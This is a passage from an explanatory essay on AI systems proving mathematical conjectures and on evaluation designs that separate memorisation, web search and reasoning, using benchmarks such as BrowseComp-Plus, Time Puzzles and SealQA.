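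The nine mathematicians drew different conclusions from this. Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have original, ingenious ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the nine would have found a counterexample in a similar time if they had had any reason to look for one. Nobody can now test her claim, but it suggests that much of the achievement was choosing what to try. Shankar's reading of the model's written reasoning supports this, since most of that reasoning is about building a counterexample rather than proving the conjecture.

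Wood also objects that the model's paper doesn't properly cite closely related work. Readers would assume that a human author who left out this work didn't know about it. They can't assume this about a model trained on most of the literature, so a missing citation is poor evidence that an idea was new to the model.

### Measuring the distance from known methods

Gowers suggests a way to make the dispute about known techniques less all-or-nothing. Imagine giving an expert the shortest set of hints that would let them reconstruct a proof. If the hints take *k* bits of information to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty of the proof is roughly

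2^*k* + *t*

The first term is there because an expert without hints could try every possible set of hints. Ten bits allow 1,024 possibilities, and twenty bits allow about a million. A machine that can keep trying for longer could therefore get through more bits than a person, even without better ideas.

For the unit distance problem, one hint might be to look for a counterexample. This hint is only one bit, but Gowers would count it as more because it was so surprising. Sawin proposed another hint, to try number systems of increasing complexity with primes of limited size. Gowers guesses that the whole list of hints would be fairly short. He thinks an expert would have needed many more to find Guth and Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture, a proof that brought several unexpected ideas into the subject.

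Nobody has a working version of this measure, and it depends on which experts receive the hints. Still, it describes these cases better than a choice between "known" and "new". Someone like Pomerance would need very few hints to find the proof of problem 728. For problem 1196, an expert would probably need one good hint about which chain to use. A Leipzig question might take several routine hints.

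Gowers admitted he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. But he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be "hard to explain away as easier than expected", and before long it did.

### The proofs of November 2026

In November 2026, AI systems proved several of the best-known conjectures in mathematics and computer science, including the Riemann hypothesis. One of them, VP ≠ VNP, is about two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table of any size, the permanent is the determinant formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. Changing the signs makes the calculation far harder. A computer can find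 the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* table using a number of additions and multiplications polynomial in *n*, while the best methods for the permanent take about 2^*n*. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no polynomial method exists for the permanent.

Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares their lower bounds on the number of steps. Anthropic's grows like exp((log *n*)^(4/3)), up to a constant in the exponent, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound equals *n* raised to the power (log *n*)^(1/3), which keeps growing with *n*, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial.

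OpenAI's model probably didn't copy Anthropic's proof, although the roughly four hours between the two releases were enough for a search agent to open the paper. OpenAI's proof differs at some key steps and gives a weaker bound, which would be strange if the model had copied the stronger result. Anthropic's model had no published proof to find.

There is also some evidence that these proofs needed new methods. That August, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson was excited by an AI proof that the permanent needs at least about *n*² log log *n* steps, barely more than *n*². Getting from there to a bound that grows faster than every polynomial was an enormous jump. In the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) writes that Tom Gur at Cambridge thinks the work goes far beyond earlier techniques. Varun Kanade at Oxford adds that proving P ≠ NP, the conjecture's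 more famous relative, will need further new methods.

### Two more conjectures, and a wrong consensus

Earlier that month, a research system at Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system ran a non-public Anthropic model and that the proof has a complete Lean version. The conjecture is about polynomials in many inputs, each either 0 or 1, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. If the value varies by a reasonable amount over random inputs, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. The minimum size of that influence can depend on the polynomial's degree but not on the number of inputs.

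The degree 1 case is easy. The absolute values of the weights on the inputs add up to at most 1, so the variance is at most a quarter of the largest weight. If the variance isn't tiny, the largest weight can't be tiny. The general case had been open since 2009. The main consequence of the general result is that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, mentions an attempted proof in 2019 that turned out to be wrong. A failed attempt alone doesn't show that the proof needed a new method, because people had also tried the unit distance problem for decades, and most of what its solution needed was already in print.

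The school method for multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and later researchers lowered it further. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often told him with extreme confidence that the answer was 2.

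On 6 October, OpenAI released a method that achieves 9/4, so by November a search agent could have found that half of the answer. It couldn't have found the other half, a proof that no method does better. Aaronson had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

For both the unit distance and matrix multiplication problems, a model that relied on the opinions in the literature would probably have set out to prove the wrong thing. This makes lookup an even less plausible explanation than usual, because a search would most likely have found a mistaken opinion.

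### Three meanings of "novel", case by case

The table applies the three meanings of "novel" to each case at the time when AI solved it:

| Case | When people posed it | New to the model? | Answer new to the public record? | New method needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig questions | Spring 2026 | Yes in May, less certain by September | Yes, though the contributors knew it | No |
| Problem 333 | By 1977 | Doubtful, as the answer was in print | No | No |
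| Problem 728 | 1975, corrected by January 2026 | Yes, but close to Pomerance's work | Yes | No |
| Problem 1196 | 1966 | Yes | Yes | An old formula in a new role |
| Unit distance | 1946 | Yes | Yes | Known parts in a new combination |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | 2009 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Matrix multiplication, lower bound | Late 1960s | Yes, though 9/4 was public as an upper bound | Yes | Probably |

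The models had certainly been exposed to the statements of the famous conjectures, along with decades of partial results and failed attempts. These conjectures were new to the models only in the sense that no solution was available to memorise.

The table shows that a problem's age is a poor guide to novelty. The strongest candidates for new methods are two problems about half a century old. An evaluator who accepted only post-cutoff problems would have rejected both, along with the unit distance problem. The Leipzig questions were only weeks old when the models first tried them, but they needed no new method. The AIME questions with old versions online were just as recent and required even less new work.

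A problem's age also doesn't show that it is hard or that its solution is new. Problem 333 was old, but its answer was in print. Problem 728 was nominally old, but people had had almost no time to work on the version that counted.

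## How a test can tell memory, search and reasoning apart

To find out how a model gets its answers, an evaluator can change what the model has access to and compare its scores. Han and colleagues carried out part of the design below by comparing search settings, but they had no matching set of newer questions.

### One model in three conditions

Take two sets of contest problems with similar difficulty ratings, one from before the model's training cutoff and one from after it. People have posted solutions to both. The model attempts each problem in three conditions:

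- without search
- with search, but with the pages that give the answer blocked
- with search of the whole web

The instructions, the time limit and the other tools should stay the same. All the runs should take place within a few days, because people keep posting solutions.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the model solves 60% of the new problems without search, 70% with the answer pages blocked and 85% with the whole web. It solves 80% of the old problems without search. Then:

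- Pages with the answer add 15 points on the new problems (85 − 70).
- Other reading, such as background on a method, adds 10 points (70 − 60).
- Without search, the model does 20 points better on the old problems (80 − 60), because it remembers some of them, because they are easier, or both.

Testing the old problems with search adds little, since a model that remembers an answer gains nothing by also finding it. An evaluator who is short of money could skip those runs.

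Which score matters depends on how someone will use the model. The 70% is more relevant to a company with unpublished problems, while someone whose questions others have already answered online can expect something nearer 85%.

### What the differences leave open

The 15 points can understate how many answers the model copied, since it could have solved some of those problems anyway. For example, it might have copied 40 answers in every 100 but needed to copy only 15 of them.

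The 10 points from other reading are a net figure. Searching can use up a model's budget, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol left 16 of the Leipzig questions unanswered, so the model might gain 16 problems in every 100 and lose 6. Some of the gains could come from near-duplicates. A page about almost the same domino board might not be blocked, because it doesn't give the answer to the September puzzle, but it could still leave the model very little to work out.

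A second model can again help separate memory from difficulty in the 20-point gap. If an older model, trained before either set appeared, solves 50% of the old problems and 45% of the new ones, the new set is probably about 5 points harder, which leaves about 15 points for memory. This correction is rough, because a difference in difficulty that lowers a weak model's score by 5 points may not affect a strong model's score.

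The 60% score on new problems without search is the best measure of reasoning here. It can still include solutions remembered from older versions of the problems, as with the AIME questions, so the evaluator has to check for those separately.

### How many problems it takes

When the same problems appear in two conditions, the uncertainty depends on how many results change. If the model gains a share *g* of the *n* problems and loses a share *l*, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about:

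1.96 × √((*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²) / *n*)

Assume that unblocking the answer pages gains 18% of the problems and loses 3%, and that other reading gains 16% and loses 6%. The old and new sets contain different problems, so for that comparison the variation in both scores counts in full:

1.96 × √((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / *n*)

| Comparison | Difference | Margin with 100 problems | Margin with 400 | Problems needed for a margin of 5 points |
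|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search and blocked search | 15 points | ±8.5 | ±4.2 | About 290 |
| Blocked search and no search | 10 points | ±9.0 | ±4.5 | About 325 |
| Old and new, no search | 20 points | ±12.4 | ±6.2 | About 615 in each set |

With 100 problems, the benefit of other reading could be anywhere from 1 to 19 points. Few sources supply hundreds of new problems at once. The August edition of ArXivMath had 57 questions, which would give a margin of error of about 11 points on the effect of answer pages. An evaluator would therefore have to combine several months of questions or accept that the test will detect only large effects.

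Running each problem several times reduces the effect of luck on the result, but a set of only 30 problems may still not be typical.

### A fixed collection of documents

Nobody can list every page on the live web that reveals an answer. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They kept 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, collected pages that support each part of the answer, and added others that look relevant but don't help. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking the evidence.

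The researchers could then change the search engine while keeping the model and the documents the same. One engine, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The other, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a neural network that compares meanings.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
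| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

The better engine added between 10 and 21 points to these models' scores, and more than doubled those of Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. With Google's live search, GPT-5 scored 59.9%, between its two results on the fixed collection. Scores reported "with search" can therefore come from quite different tests. Anyone comparing two models should give both the same engine, or say that they are comparing whole products.

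Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, and it answered 93.5% of the questions. Most of its failures with search therefore happened because the search didn't supply the text it needed, not because it couldn't understand that text. Some of these failures were due to the search tool showing only the first few hundred words of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its score with the better search engine rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

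Without search, o3 and GPT-5 score higher than the other models, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these two may have been trained on BrowseComp. The two models may instead have memorized more obscure facts in general, and we can't tell which from the scores.

A fixed collection is useful for a reasoning test because the evaluator can delete the answers and keep the background reading. Epoch AI's offline library of mathematics papers does something similar for the Erdős conjectures. The evaluator can still miss a document that gives the answer indirectly, and Chen and colleagues can't guarantee that they labelled every useful document. OpenAI's o3 proposed the first set of supporting pages, so the collection may favour pages that o3 finds easily. The researchers dropped 436 questions, mostly because they couldn't collect enough evidence for them, so the remaining questions may be easier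 to research. A collection also goes out of date, so testing a model on last week's puzzles would require a new one.

### Block lists and logs

A block list takes much less work, but it can block too little or too much. If it misses some answer pages, the score in the blocked condition will be too high. In the invented example, if missed pages contributed 4 of the 70 points, the true split would be 19 points from answer pages and 6 from other reading. If the list is too broad, the score will be too low. Blocking the whole forum would hide the domino thread but also years of posts about counting coverings, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the drop in score from losing those posts to the missing answer.

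Han and colleagues recommend using several filters, because each will miss something. An evaluator can first block sites that have no legitimate use in the test, then search the retrieved text for the exact wording of the questions, and then have people or language models read the logs. A search for exact wording would miss a translation of the domino thread, but a person reading the log might notice it.

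El Lahib and colleagues recommend using stored copies of web pages instead of relying on a search engine's date filter. A copy of the web from 31 August can't contain the September thread, whatever name or language its author used. But it can contain an older version of the puzzle, and no archive holds the whole web.

A log of the pages an agent opened shows which answers might be copies. The evaluator can then block those pages and rerun the affected problems, which takes less compute than rerunning the whole test. The reruns should include problems that the agent got wrong. Success on a hard problem is partly luck, so rerunning only the successes would tend to lower the score even if the leaks had made no difference.

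*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* calls an evaluation with an answer leak "fundamentally invalid". This seems too strong when the agent solves the problem again with the page that leaked the answer blocked, as Opus 4.6 often did on BrowseComp.

Logs have gaps too. They don't show what a model remembered, and a search engine's preview can reveal an answer even if the agent never opens the page. Companies may not want to publish their agents' full logs, so Han and colleagues suggest that they publish summaries instead. The researchers also warn that full logs can spread a test's questions and answers to new places on the web, but they published theirs so that others could check the results.

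### Puzzles made by rule

A program can write new puzzles on the morning of a test. *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (Wang and Dong, 2026) uses one to combine clues about a date, and the model must list every date that fits. In an invented example with the same kinds of clue, the year is a leap year, Barack Obama is president of the United States, and the date is the second Friday in April. The answers are 13 April 2012 and 8 April 2016.

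Each of their 600 puzzles includes one of 50 historical facts that are easy to look up. All the facts are old, but the program combines them with other clues in new ways. A second version of each puzzle spells out the relevant dates, so the model no longer has to know or find them. To check whether 600 puzzles were enough, Wang and Dong also generated a fresh set and repeated the test. The table gives the scores without tools:

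| Model | Dates left out | Dates spelled out | Fresh set, dates left out | Fresh set, dates spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 84.7% | 50.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2% | 63.0% | 29.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.8% | 60.2% | 16.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 9.3% | 41.8% | 11.0% | 42.7% |

On the first set, GPT-5 scored 29 points higher when it was given the dates. In a further test on half of the puzzles, web search raised the scores, but models nearly always did better still when they were given the dates. So search didn't fully make up for missing knowledge, even when the facts were easy to find. Letting GPT-5 run code lowered its score on the puzzles that left out the dates.

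A useful fourth condition would give the model all the background it needs. If the model solves 70% of the new problems with search blocked and 90% with that background, better searching could raise its score by up to 20 percentage points without any improvement in its reasoning.

Rule-made puzzles also help control for difficulty. An evaluator can publish one set, wait until a new model has been trained, and compare the model's scores on that set and a fresh one from the same program. A large drop on the fresh set would then be hard to attribute to harder puzzles, though a small one could still be chance. GPT-5 scored 5.2 points lower on the fresh set, and Wang and Dong call the differences negligible. That is reasonable for GPT-5, because scores on two sets of 600 puzzles could differ by about 5.6 points by chance. But an evaluator who expected to find memorisation might have taken the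 same drop as evidence of it.

Wang and Dong have published their program, so a developer could weaken this method by training a model on a million date puzzles until a new one took very little reasoning. They also acknowledge that clues built from templates may lack the ambiguity and conflicting evidence of real questions.

Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) go further and generate the facts as well. Their questions are about invented events, so a model can't remember the facts or find them online. This isolates reasoning about time more cleanly, but it can't test how well a model searches.

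### Rewritten problems

When nobody can generate new problems by rule, an evaluator can rewrite existing ones. Light rewriting removed the drop in performance at the training cutoff for two models on LiveCodeBench, but the effect of rewriting is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also rewrites the problems published after the cutoff.

To continue the invented example, suppose that rewriting the problems lowers the score without search from 80% to 68% on the old ones and from 60% to 58% on the new ones. The 2-point fall on the new problems suggests that rewriting makes a problem slightly harder. The other 10 points lost on the old problems probably come from the model no longer recognising the wording, which would explain half of the original 20-point gap. The rest could arise because the old problems are easier, or because the model remembers methods that still work after the wording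 changes.

Rewriting a problem does less to stop a model from looking it up. A search engine that compares meanings may still find the original, and an agent can recognise that a puzzle about "dimers" is really about dominoes.

A better way to detect copying is to change the problem in a way that changes its answer. In the domino puzzle, the evaluator could move the missing square. A model that still gives the number for the original board has almost certainly remembered it or looked it up. The evaluator has to choose the new position carefully, because if the squares are coloured like a chessboard, each domino covers one square of each colour. Moving the hole to a square of the other colour therefore makes a covering impossible, so the answer becomes zero and the puzzle becomes much easier for anyone who knows the colouring argument.

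### SealQA before and after its release

If agents find a test's answers online, scores should rise after the test is released. In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models on their hard-to-search factual questions before and after publishing them in June 2025. The main set has 111 questions. The researchers warn that they couldn't stop later agents from opening the published dataset.

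| Model | When tested | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Before release | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o3 | Before release | Not tested | 14.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | After release | 0.9% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | After release | 6.3% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | After release | 15.3% | 43.2% |

GPT-4.1's scores of zero can't be used to measure progress, because Pham and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4.1 and four other models had failed on every attempt. The 29-point rise from o3 to GPT-5 is more informative. It is too large to be chance on 111 questions, but both the model and the date changed.

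Copied answers are unlikely to explain most of it. An agent that regularly found the dataset should have scored far more than 43%. Other models had the same opportunity and did worse. Grok 4, which xAI released a month after the questions came out, scored 20.7% with its own search tool. The result for gpt-oss-120b is weaker evidence, because the model received Google results in its prompt and didn't choose which pages to open.

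GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4.1 without search, scoring 37.8% compared with 15.0% on a larger set of 254 questions. Pages published in June 2025 can't have caused the difference if OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024 for GPT-5 is right.

The larger set can be divided by the year in which each answer last changed:

| Model and condition | Before 2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with search | 45.9% | 15.4% | 14.5% |
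| GPT-5 without search | 50.0% | 30.8% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 67.1% | 61.5% | 58.0% |

Without search, GPT-5 did much worse on recent facts than on older ones, as expected if it was relying on memory. With search, most of that difference disappeared. Copying from the dataset could produce this pattern, since the dataset contains the answers for every year, but a better search agent could produce it too.

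To find out, the researchers would need to run GPT-5 again with copies of the dataset blocked. Running o3 again after the release would also help, since the model would be the same, but other new pages and changes to the search engine could affect the result too.

An evaluator also can't assume that search helps. DeepSeek-R1's score on the larger set fell from 22.4% to 11.0% when Google results were added to its prompt. A model like that could copy some answers from search results and still might not score lower with search switched off, so the absence of a drop wouldn't rule out copying.

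### Reading a report of a solved puzzle

Most reports that a model has solved a recent puzzle describe one run without any of these controls. Readers can still ask five questions:

1. Was search on, and did the model use it?
2. Was an answer public on the day of the test, whatever the date of the puzzle?
3. Was there a near-duplicate, and how much of its solution would the model have needed to change?
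4. Did anyone log the pages that the model opened?
5. How often does the same model solve the puzzle without search?

Suppose that a model with a June training cutoff gives the right number for the September domino puzzle. The same success can support quite different claims:

| Search | Answer public | Near-duplicate | Pages opened | Solved without search | Most reasonable claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
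| Off | Yes | None found | None | 7 of 10 runs | The model worked the answer out |
| On | No | None found | Background only | Not tried | The model worked it out with some reading |
| On | Yes | None found | The solution thread | 0 of 10 runs | The model can find a posted answer |
| On | Yes | None found | The solution thread | 7 of 10 runs | The model can work it out, even if it copied this time |
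| On | Yes | None found | No log | Not tried | The model can get the answer, but nobody knows how |
| Off | Yes | Same board in an old competition | None | 10 of 10 runs | The model can recall or adapt an old solution |

If the model failed ten times without search, it probably solves the puzzle alone no more than about a quarter of the time. That wouldn't prove it copied the answer when it could search, because it may have needed only a page that explained the method. Blocking the solution thread and leaving the rest of the web available would test whether it needed the thread.

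Irpan's account of the MIT Mystery Hunt puzzle belongs in or near the fifth row. The model took 41 minutes, so ten runs without search would take less than seven hours. These runs would need the same version of GPT-5.2 Pro, since a newer model may have trained on the solution.
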